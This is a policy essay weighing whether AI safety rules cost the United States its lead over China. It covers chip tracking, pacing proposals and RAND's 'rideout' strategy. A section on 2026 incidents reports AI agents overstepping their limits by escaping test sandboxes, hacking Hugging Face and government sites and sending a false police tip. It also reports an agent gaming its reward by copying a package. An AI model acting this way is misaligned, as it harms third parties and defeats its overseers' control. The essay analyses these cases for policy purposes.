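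Even a delay of a few days could change who wins, so a safety measure that causes one needs some benefit to justify it. Suppose the United States would otherwise win by anything from zero to fourteen months, with every margin equally likely. Losing four or five days would then change the winner about 1 percent of the time. Many people would accept that chance of losing for a useful safety measure. Someone who thinks that coming second means permanent defeat might not, and would want to know how much risk the measure removes.

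### Rules on developers and rules on users

Costs also multiply when a rule covers many organizations. Alexander divides the AI race into three levels: the compute for training models, the models themselves, and the applications built with them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the few companies that train the largest models. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, applied to any institution that used AI to make decisions about people, including schools, hospitals and employers. Each institution would have to assess its systems every year for algorithmic discrimination, tell the people affected how the systems worked, and let them appeal.

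A small cost per organization can add up to a large total when many organizations bear it. As a made-up example, if five developers each bear $250 million a year, which is Alexander's testing figure with the tenfold allowance, the total is $1.25 billion. If 500,000 institutions each spend $10,000 on an annual assessment, the total is $5 billion.

Alexander worries more about effects that don't appear in any budget. Some institutions might never adopt AI, and some startups might fail. A large company with good lawyers might take over a market because customers are afraid to buy from anyone else. An advantage in chips wouldn't necessarily make up for any of this.

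Alexander thinks China expects to stay one or two years behind on models and to win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots. If he is right, these costs matter for competition with China, because an America with better models but hospitals that are afraid to use them would help that strategy succeed. This contest to put AI to use is different from the race to build the most powerful AI. A rule like Colorado's could leave the United States first in that race and still reduce what it gains from winning.

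In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan finds this account of China's strategy too convenient. DeepSeek's founder has said superintelligence is possible, and the Chinese government has often quickly funded technologies it considers strategic. If it did the same with AI, small costs to American developers would matter more than Alexander allows. Rules on users would be just as expensive, so the case for keeping safety rules narrow doesn't depend on Alexander being right about China.

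### Could safety measures speed a country up?

Alexander also argues that nobody yet knows whether safety rules would slow the United States down relative to China. Some rules might help the United States. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and guarding those weights against a rogue AI also guards them against Chinese spies.

Chip tracking could do more. Safety advocates want chips to carry tags that let governments check their location, partly so that countries could monitor a future pause, and these tags would also make smuggling harder. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. Without the smuggled chips, the United States would have nearly 11 times as much compute as China instead of 7.2 times.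 Tags can't remove chips that are already in China, but even a modest reduction in future smuggling could outweigh a 1 or 2 percent cost to American developers. Alexander's reader disputed that tracking would cost so little.

Unlike these two measures, which would slow China, public trust is supposed to help by speeding up the United States. Wilson argues that people fly and buy food because they expect someone to have checked the planes and the food for safety, and that tests could give people similar confidence in AI. In 2024, only 39 percent of Americans said they would trust AI at work, and 30 percent thought existing regulation was enough to keep it safe. These figures show that many people distrusted AI, but not that a compulsory test would change their minds.

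*Regulate or Compete?*, a Navigating AI Risks newsletter essay that made an early version of this reply, gives a historical example. In the early 1970s, credit card companies made customers pay for fraudulent purchases, even on stolen cards. After Congress limited customers' liability in 1974, people trusted cards more, and the payment networks, which now had to bear the losses, built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud. The law encouraged both innovation and adoption, but it worked by moving the losses onto the companies, so it is better evidence for making AI developers liable for harm than for making them run tests.

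The reader who disputed the cost of location checks also offered Europe as a counterexample. The European Union said its AI Act would help it compete, yet its AI industry is weaker than its wealth and science would suggest. Another reader replied that Europe lags in most kinds of technology, for economic and cultural as well as regulatory reasons. Neither had evidence that isolates the Act's effect.

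The case that safety measures speed a country up is therefore strongest for security and chip tracking, where the mechanism is clear and smuggling already happens on a large scale. It is much weaker for trust, because even if trust grows, wider use of AI will only indirectly help build the most powerful system, for example through revenue that developers can spend on research. Alexander adds that modest rules might prevent an accident and the heavy regulation that could follow.

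### Proposals this reply does not defend

The argument that safety measures burden a developer too little to decide the race holds only for measures that take little time. A mandatory review that stopped research for six months would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead. A review of the same length that delayed only public release would use up much less of it, although six months of lost sales could still hurt the developer.

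One of Alexander's readers pointed out that safety advocates often ask for a rule that no company may train a model with more compute than the last generation of leading models used. Such a rule would barely constrain developers on the day it took effect. After a year of fivefold growth, it would hold them to a fifth of the compute they would otherwise have used, and after two years to a twenty-fifth.

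On almost any assumption, a pause by the United States alone would set the country back enough to decide the race. In the table, a year without research reduces the compute advantage from 7.2 to 1.4. That may be too pessimistic, because chips would keep arriving during the pause and developers could use them afterwards, but they would still lose the year of research. Alexander does not defend a pause of this kind, and says most people who want a pause want a mutual one. The campaign group Pause AI, for instance, asks mainly for a treaty that China would also sign. Anthropic, which had already dropped its commitment to pause on its own, took a similar position in its stock market filing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

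Even a mutual pause might set one country back more than the other. Alexander notes that the United States is mostly building AI models while China is mostly learning to make chips. If a treaty stopped both from building models but let China keep improving its chips, China would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. To be fair, a treaty would have to either restrict chip development too, compensate the United States, or start only after China had caught up.

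A long review or a pause may still be justified, but its supporters have to argue that the danger is great enough to warrant a delay that could decide the race.

The reply may also stop holding over time. Alexander expects China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and then probably to overtake the United States, because it has more energy and manufacturing capacity. That does not look imminent. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. But a safety rule that costs 2 percent could be trivial now and decisive in the 2030s, so a government that adopts one because the cost is small should recheck the figures as China's chip industry grows.

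## The case that unsafe American systems do damage whatever China does

Another reply to the critics looks at what safety measures prevent instead of what they cost. If an American AI system breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers the same damage whether or not China is racing. A precaution that stops the break-in is therefore worth something in both cases, and a government can know this without knowing what China intends. People make the argument in four versions:

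1. An accident harms Americans first, because American companies build and test their systems on American networks.
2. An unreliable system gives the United States little military or economic advantage, even if it arrives early.
3. A system that its makers cannot control is no victory for them.
4. A serious accident brings a backlash that costs more time than the precaution would have.

The point about harm to Americans would hold even if China had no AI industry. The other three points are meant for people who care a great deal about coming first, and they amount to the claim that carelessness is a bad way to race.

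### Sheehan and Abiri

After the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that they aim for "AI safety in parallel." Each country would keep developing AI while reducing the risks, because it considers this essential to its own security, "regardless of what the other does." The most important decisions would happen inside each country, and a binding agreement would be a bonus.

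The two sides would still talk, and could warn each other of new threats and compare ways of testing whether a model can, for example, evade human control. Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The talks would not require trust, since officials can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if China offers more safety only in exchange for looser chip controls. That fits the rest of the argument, because a country that needs safety for its own sake should not need concessions in return for it.

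Sheehan admits that this approach may not be enough. The essay also contains no estimate of how much time any particular measure would take, so it offers both governments a reason to value safety but no guidance on which delays to accept.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes a more combative case. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri thinks this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down badly, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

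Abiri answers the first by reporting that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards accepts lasting risks for a brief advantage. Those figures date from 2025, and a gap in test scores is not the same as a lead in months. Abiri's answer to the second relies partly on the claim that good environmental rules pay for themselves, which economists have disputed since the 1990s. Another example is the Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that a well-run review is faster than a badly run one, but critics of AI rules are comparing review with no review at all.

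The third assumption matters most here. Abiri argues that a country that removes its rules makes itself less secure in each of three periods: the next year or so, when the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks; the following two years, when AI may help people make biological weapons; and a later period in which systems match or exceed human abilities. Abiri concludes that precautionary rules have few downsides if the most powerful systems never arrive and many benefits if they do. That is nearly a no-regret claim, but as with the Federation of American Scientists, the uncertainty is about the technology, not about China.

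### The incidents of 2026

When Abiri wrote, the evidence that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes came mostly from staged experiments. In July 2026, such behavior occurred outside the laboratory.

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to learn what safeguards they need. During one such test, AI agents got out of the closed environment, or sandbox, they were supposed to work in and attacked other companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its main models, also took part. Many of the 898 tasks in the test may have had no solution. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere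 instead of giving up.

The agents' main target was Hugging Face, whose site developers use to store and share AI models. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), thousands of agents left the sandbox and hundreds joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials to the company's messaging system. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. None of this raised their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answers and were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

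The known damage was limited. According to a summary by Paubox, an email security company, Hugging Face said that the intruders had reached a small set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI (2026) said in an early statement that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. By late September, Kahn reported, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and some in which agents leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another agent escaped and sent queries to a public chatbot.

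After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, which Fortune covered, a small Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

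On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. These are opinions, but they come from people who can see the models, and they run against the employees' financial interests.

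OpenAI weakened the safeguards for its July test to see the most its models could do. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Some agents also refused to join in, and one described the hacking as clearly unethical. So the incident does not show that ChatGPT users face agents like these.

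The harm happened during a test and came mostly from a model OpenAI never planned to release, so a law requiring a six-week safety test before public release would not have prevented it. More testing of this kind without better isolation would have made it more likely. Monitoring would have helped. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

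### Harm to Americans

The incidents only loosely fit the claim that accidents hurt Americans first. They harmed OpenAI, American government websites and a company based in New York, but also Australia's government. A system with internet access can do damage anywhere, so a Chinese accident could hurt Americans, and American precautions protect them from only some of the world's unsafe systems. In March 2026 developers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and then tried, unprompted, to mine cryptocurrency, according to *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026).

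The size of the harm matters more than where it happens. The theft of a few datasets is a small loss compared with what critics fear from coming second, and if accidents stayed at that scale, preventing them would not justify a delay that had any real chance of deciding the race. Supporters of safety measures expect larger accidents. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said that many other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, would soon have similar abilities. Supporters therefore have to argue from what more capable agents might do, because the incidents of 2026 are evidence of how such agents behave but not of how much harm they will cause.

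### Whether an unreliable system helps its owner

The Pentagon's 2026 strategy memorandum treated slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. One answer is that a badly aligned system may not be worth having early, because models that companies dare not use add less to a country's lead than they appear to. OpenAI had paid to train the research model behind most of the July attack, but within weeks of the attack it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The company later held back other models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

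Unreliability could also slow automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. OpenAI describes an agent that was assigned to recreate a software package but instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the system's makers wanted. A company that hands much of its research to such agents may overestimate how fast it is moving.

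But an unreliable system can still be useful. The July agents did badly at the task OpenAI had set but were very good at breaking into computers, and a government that wanted to sabotage an enemy's networks might accept a good deal of unpredictability. The argument is stronger for work that needs the right answer every time, such as logistics or medicine, than for work meant to do damage.

The argument is also awkward for supporters of regulation because, as Krishnan pointed out, companies already have a reason to fix unreliable systems if those systems are worth little. This argument gives a government less reason to require those fixes than to pay for research that no single company would fund. A requirement still helps when a company bears only part of the harm, as when its agents break into somebody else's servers.

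### Winning with a system that nobody controls

The most dramatic version of this argument concerns systems powerful enough to decide the race. Abiri describes countries "racing to be the first to push a button we cannot un-push." If the winner cannot control the system it has built, it does not gain the advantage it was racing for.

Abiri answers three arguments for racing toward such systems. One is that democracies must build them first so that the most powerful AI reflects their values, a view Abiri attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Abiri replies that coming first does not ensure safety, because rivals can steal or copy a system and strip out its safeguards. After the weights of an early Meta model leaked in March 2023, other people quickly built a family of models from it.

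A second argument is that researchers can learn to control advanced systems only by working with them, so rules that hold back development also hold back safety. Abiri points out that researchers already have full access to systems that deceive and cheat, yet they still struggle to correct them. Research can also continue under rules. At a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, geneticists agreed on safety conditions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and decades of productive work followed without a reported public health incident.

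According to a third argument, an early lead in AI compounds while safety discoveries spread to everyone, so a country that slows down gives up its lead and gets nothing in return. Abiri's reply to this is weak. It relies on the treaty banning chemical weapons, the Bletchley Declaration (an international statement on AI safety from November 2023), and the government AI safety institutes that followed. In none of these cases did a country slow down in a technology that improves itself and keep its lead.

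The strength of this version of the argument depends on how likely a loss of control is. If any system built in a hurry were certain to escape its makers, coming first would have no value, and nobody would regret a precaution that stopped the attempt. The argument would fail if hurried systems were certain to obey. Almost everyone's estimate lies between these extremes, so they must weigh the chance of losing control against the harm of coming second. Abiri mostly argues as if hurried systems were certain to escape. A person who thinks the chance is 2 percent and that defeat would be permanent can accept all of Abiri's reasoning about what uncontrolled systems would do and still want to race.

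The July incident raises the estimate but doesn't settle it. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which tests AI models, as saying that the incident suggests "we don't know how to reliably control these models." OpenAI employees had noticed an agent reaching the internet in late May, yet the leaders who dealt with an outage in July did not understand what the agents were doing. But OpenAI shut the activity down soon after tracing it. The agents were "out of control" in the sense that they acted without permission, but people could still switch them off, and Abiri's argument requires systems that can prevent that.

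### Backlash and lost time

OpenAI's pauses after two incidents offer a test of the claim that accidents delay developers more than precautions do. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The two pauses total about 25 days. By the estimates given earlier, ten safety measures that each raised training costs by 1 percent would delay a developer by about 23 days.

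OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new controls. In August the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. But this comparison makes the case for precaution look stronger than it is. Smaller training runs went ahead during the summer, and part of the slowdown had another cause. OpenAI thought the hacking ability of a coming model, Astra, might be at the most dangerous level in its safety policy. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so some delay might have come without any accident.

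Prevention also takes substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much as the model activity it covers, and that use continues after a pause ends. The company also spent the pauses installing controls that it would have needed eventually. The accident therefore lost only the extra time needed to install them in an emergency, with training stopped, rather than earlier, while training continued. Nobody has published that figure.

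Members of Congress reacted in July by introducing an "AI Kill Switch Act," according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped more than 80 times and carried out unauthorized cyberattacks (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Both the bill and the lawsuit may fail, but if either succeeds, American developers could face heavier duties than the safety plans and tests that many of them opposed.

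### Two precedents from the Cold War

The United States had a fatal accident during an earlier race, the one to the Moon. On January 27, 1967, a fire in the spacecraft killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo mission. The cabin contained pressurized pure oxygen and a lot of material that burned easily in it, and the hatch opened inward, so the pressure from the fire held it shut. The rocket had no fuel in it, and NASA's review board found that the people responsible for the rehearsal had failed to recognize it as hazardous. As with OpenAI's July evaluation, the accident happened during a test that was supposed to be safe.

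NASA redesigned the spacecraft with a hatch that opened outward quickly, fewer flammable materials and a less dangerous mix of gases in the cabin on the launch pad. No American flew in space until Apollo 7 launched on October 11, 1968, more than twenty months after the fatal fire. A better hatch and safer materials would presumably have taken less time if NASA had ordered them before the fire.

That supports the backlash argument, with two reservations. First, the fire did not delay the Moon landing by twenty months, because the Saturn V rocket and the lunar lander were not ready in early 1967, and NASA went on testing both without crews during the halt. Second, the United States still won, and it was lucky that its rival had an accident too. The Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1 crashed in April 1967, and the Soviet Union then flew no crews for eighteen months. If Soviet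 engineers had been more careful that spring, the American accident might have mattered much more. A racing country can lose a great deal of time to its own carelessness, but that decides the race only if the other side avoids the same mistake.

The other precedent is a precaution taken before any disaster. By the early 1960s the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them with allied forces, and little more than guards prevented unauthorized use. On June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces, so that they would not work until someone entered the right code. Military officers worried that the code might not arrive in time during a surprise attack, or that the lock might fail. Kennedy gave the order at one of the tensest points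 in the rivalry with the Soviet Union, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, and did not wait for the Soviets to lock their weapons first.

This is safety in parallel in Sheehan's sense, because an unauthorized American launch would have been a catastrophe for the United States whatever Soviet leaders intended. The government also took the officers' worry into account. It first put locks on the weapons most at risk of misuse, and it left the Navy's missile submarines, which are hard to reach by radio, without comparable locks for decades. Even an installed lock can be of little use. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force denied it.

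The locks are a better precedent for some AI safety measures than for others. They made existing weapons slightly slower to fire but did not delay the development of new ones. Monitoring AI agents or limiting what they can reach is similar, but a rule that halts research for months is different. Kennedy's order does not show how the government would have treated a safety measure that might have let the Soviet Union build a decisive weapon first.

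### A benefit in every case may not be a net benefit in every case

Critics can accept that unsafe American systems do damage whatever China does and still deny that safety measures are no-regret. Suppose a test prevents accidents that would set the United States back 10 points whether or not China is racing. The delay sets the country back 1 point if China is not racing and 15 if it is. The test then leaves the country 9 points better off if China is not racing but 5 points worse off if it is, so it is a mistake in a race.

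This objection is logically correct, so the argument from damage cannot stand alone. One way supporters can strengthen it is to argue that the delay is also trivial. If the test sets the US back 2 points in a race instead of 15, it is worth having whether or not China is racing, and is therefore no-regret on balance.

They can also argue that the 15 points are too many. That number assumes that the system the United States would rush to finish is worth having. If one hurried system in three turned out to be unusable, as OpenAI's research model did, coming first by hurrying would be worth a third less, and the 15 points would fall to 10, the same number the test saves. The arguments about unreliable and uncontrollable systems therefore reduce what the country gives up by being careful, which the argument about harm to Americans cannot do. The one-in-three figure is invented, and someone who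 thinks that hurried systems nearly always work would hardly change the 15.

Supporters can instead choose better isolation and monitoring, the precautions most relevant to the July incident. These use computing power and engineers' time but need not stop research for weeks if a developer adopts them early. A critic can fairly answer that this argument defends those precautions but does not strengthen the case for the compulsory test.

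### A careless rival may build it anyway

The other main objection is that an unsafe system would be a disaster, but American caution would not prevent it. If the United States holds back and China builds the same system without safeguards a few months later, the disaster still happens. Anthropic reasoned similarly about its competitors when it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. Abiri's evidence strengthens the objection, because if capabilities spread between countries within months, whatever one country declines to build will soon appear in the other. Critics can add that the cautious country will have lost its influence over what happens next.

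This argument holds for damage that adds up, such as break-ins, leaks and false police reports. If careless American systems and careless Chinese systems each cause a hundred break-ins a year, American care prevents a hundred of them whatever Chinese developers do. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe that can happen only once. If a Chinese system is going to cause it anyway, American care can at most change when it happens. If the Chinese system might turn out to be safe, American care still lowers the total risk, but by less than it would if the United States were the only country building such a system. The possibility that China is racing is therefore a weak objection to precautions that stop ordinary accidents, but a serious one to a unilateral delay whose whole purpose is to avert a global disaster.

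One reply is that the rival may not be so careless. Abiri notes that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months while they assessed it. According to Sheehan, though, China's early rules were mainly about controlling information, so the delay is weak evidence about whether Chinese developers guard against loss of control. The Alibaba incident suggests that Chinese systems have the same faults as American ones and that Chinese developers have the same selfish reasons to correct them.

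Another reply is that the careless rival may get its system from the United States. A developer that rushes is more likely to leave its models' weights poorly protected, and a rival that steals them gets the capability without having to develop any safeguards. In that case, American haste is part of the reason the rival has the system. This is a good argument for security measures, but not for a six-week test that doesn't protect the weights.

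A careful American developer that is several months ahead can use some of that time to strengthen defenses before a careless rival's system arrives, which makes the world safer even if that system arrives on schedule. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work before long, including defending against other models. The developer can prepare this way only while it has a lead, and a country that is five weeks ahead loses its lead if it accepts a six-week delay.

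Sheehan's exchanges address the problem more directly, by trying to make the rival less careless. If China will build powerful systems whatever the United States does, Americans gain when Chinese developers know how to test them for dangerous behavior. Sheehan acknowledges that learning to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan would have the two sides discuss only their general approach to testing.

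## The case for small regrets and prepared options

Supporters of safety measures can also concede that every measure has drawbacks and that some will turn out to have been a waste. A family whose house never burns down gets nothing back for its fire insurance premiums, but few people would call the insurance a mistake. On this view, a government should look for measures whose worst case is a small mistake, and for ways to prepare an action without yet taking it, instead of applying a "no regret" test.

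Savage's minimax regret rule favors small mistakes over large ones. Preparation has the further advantage of letting a government put off an expensive decision until it knows more.

### What the ability to slow down later is worth

Economists call the value of being able to choose later, with better information, option value. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that automated AI research becomes dangerous within a few years, and that a warning sign would appear first. The government can slow research now and lose 20 points. It can do nothing and lose 100 points if the danger comes. Or it can lose 1 point preparing the staff, measuring tools and agreements that a slowdown would need, then slow research only if the warning sign appears, losing another 20. The numbers are invented, and the table shows losses, so lower is better.

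| | Danger comes (1 in 10) | No danger (9 in 10) | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Prepare, then slow down if warned | 21 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Preparing is never the best choice in hindsight. The government would have done slightly better to slow down at once if the danger comes, or to do nothing if it doesn't. Preparation therefore fails a strict no-regret test, even though it has by far the lowest average loss and the smallest worst-case regret.

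In the table, the government's lowest possible average loss without preparation is 10. With preparation, it would be 2 if the preparations themselves added no loss. The option therefore reduces the average loss by up to 8 points, and the government should prepare it if doing so adds less than that.

The loss from a slowdown depends on the race with China. It might be 5 points instead of 20 if America has a long lead, but 150 if the lead is only a few weeks, which is more than the loss from the danger itself. A government that has only prepared to slow down can look at the race when the warning comes and decide against it, having lost 1 point on the preparations. So even in a close race, where the opportunity-cost argument against slowing down is strong, it is a weak argument against preparing to.

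However, an option has little value in a close race if nobody would use it then. A slowdown that China joined could be used in more situations than a unilateral one, so many of the proposals focus on tools for an international agreement.

An if-then measure specifies in advance what should happen if a particular sign appears. It can be a plan, which leaves the final decision open, or a binding commitment. A commitment gives up some option value, since a government that has made one must slow down even if the race is very close. But it also gives companies less chance to talk the government out of slowing down at the last moment. Anthropic's original promise to pause was a binding commitment, and the company dropped it once its competitors kept going.

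### The pacing letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies, employees of the leading AI developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary.

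Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On the day of publication, about 10 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory had signed, according to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Senior people signed at higher rates. The letter is good evidence that many people who build these systems want the option to exist, but we can infer little from it about what most of their colleagues think.

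Mowshowitz insists that preparing to be able to slow down is different from slowing down now. OpenAI's Sam Altman also spoke of a possible future need, telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the standard model of this problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better individually by pressing on. This dilemma explains why employees of competing companies would ask a government for help.

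### If-then pacing and five criteria

In August, the Institute for Progress examined the letter's reasoning. It found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research fully. It considered the other two claims, that automation would be seriously dangerous and that an option to pace is a good response, harder to measure but impossible to rule out. It concluded that some preparation was justified, and proposed that near-term measures should:

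1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
3. have low costs, or clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
4. avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse

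The requirement of low costs or clear benefits is a low-regret test, but like the Federation of American Scientists' definition, it concerns uncertainty about the technology. The rule about cautious countries accounts for the rival. A measure that satisfies both should be at most a small mistake, whether or not the technology proves dangerous and whether or not China is racing.

The Institute for Progress found the word "pacing" vague and gave it an if-then definition. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications, or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, but the institute wants to prevent something like a sudden leap in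 hacking ability every week or every day.

The thresholds might include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, an AI system designing a biological weapon that someone could make with cheap commercial equipment, or a series of incidents that together cause a certain amount of harm. The Institute for Progress offers these only as illustrations. It wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop guidelines with the companies, but it does not ask anyone to commit to following them. The plan is not binding, since crossing a threshold would only trigger consideration of a shift in resources.

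Most of the 23 recommendations are preparations. One would give the Center at least $84 million a year and station some of its staff inside AI companies. Taxpayers would provide the money, which is about a third of a percent of what Anthropic probably spends on research compute in a year. A better-informed government is useful even if nobody ever fully automates AI research, so the proposal easily meets the low-cost requirement. The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss, because an agency that has people inside the companies, pays for some of their security work and advises on export controls could favor some companies over others.

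Other recommendations concern verification, or ways for one country to check how another uses its AI chips. Meters on a data center's power supply might show whether it is training models or only running them, because training draws power in large, synchronized peaks. An automatic check could also rerun a small sample of a data center's work and compare the results, much as tax authorities audit only some returns. The Institute for Progress reports that, on some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods, and estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars.

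Verification is the clearest example of a prepared option. Developing the tools for it barely slows a country in the race, but they lose most of their value if no agreement is ever signed. Verification also fits the rule about cautious countries, because a country that can check its rival can slow down without relying on trust. Without verification tools, an agreement would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centers down, and the Institute for Progress warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing.

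A third proposal, a government data center secure enough to resist foreign intelligence services, does best on the criteria. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, estimates that a trial version would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full-scale one $277 million to $345 million. The center would make model weights harder to steal, which would help the United States in a race, and testers could study dangerous models there with less risk of an escape like the one in July.

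The compulsory six-week test does worse. It would slow the spread of AI capabilities if it delayed every release, and it would put the more cautious country at a disadvantage if it halted research only at American companies. The criteria avoid large regrets partly by excluding the measures critics object to most.

### Riding out the race

RAND has applied similar reasoning to national security in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do many important tasks as well as people can. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous and driven by the expectation that the first country to reach it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course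 events take, and keep as many long-term options as it can. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or restrict its pace.

Frelinger and Mueller's proposal is inspired by the Cold War. Once both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, neither had to strike first for fear of losing them. The proposal would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare the armed forces to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. According to *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous review on a blog, the measures include dispersing and hardening infrastructure and creating an agency to develop countermeasures.

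The same review lists the assumptions that RAND finds behind a sprint to AGI: the United States arrives first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack beforehand, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. Each may be plausible, but the case for a sprint depends on all of them. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

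Unlike a safety test, resilience is worth most when the race goes badly. If China wins, a country that can withstand AI-enabled attacks loses less than one that cannot. Rideout therefore makes second place more bearable, which weakens the critics' premise that coming first is worth a very great deal. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also treats resilience as part of competing well.

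In September RAND published a broader strategy, called "Freedom of Action," which Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 473*. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and signed the pacing letter. The RAND strategy turns on five unknowns:

- how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI systems can coexist stably
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development
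- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether a government can suppress domestic or foreign AI programs

Going it alone makes more sense if the United States could gain a decisive lead and keep it, while buying time makes more sense if the danger is near. Since nobody knows which situation the country is in, RAND recommends spending money now on capacities that several strategies would need, including "break-glass" plans for a crisis. Knowing whether China is racing would not remove the uncertainty, because a government could be right about China's intentions and still choose badly if it misjudged how near the danger was.

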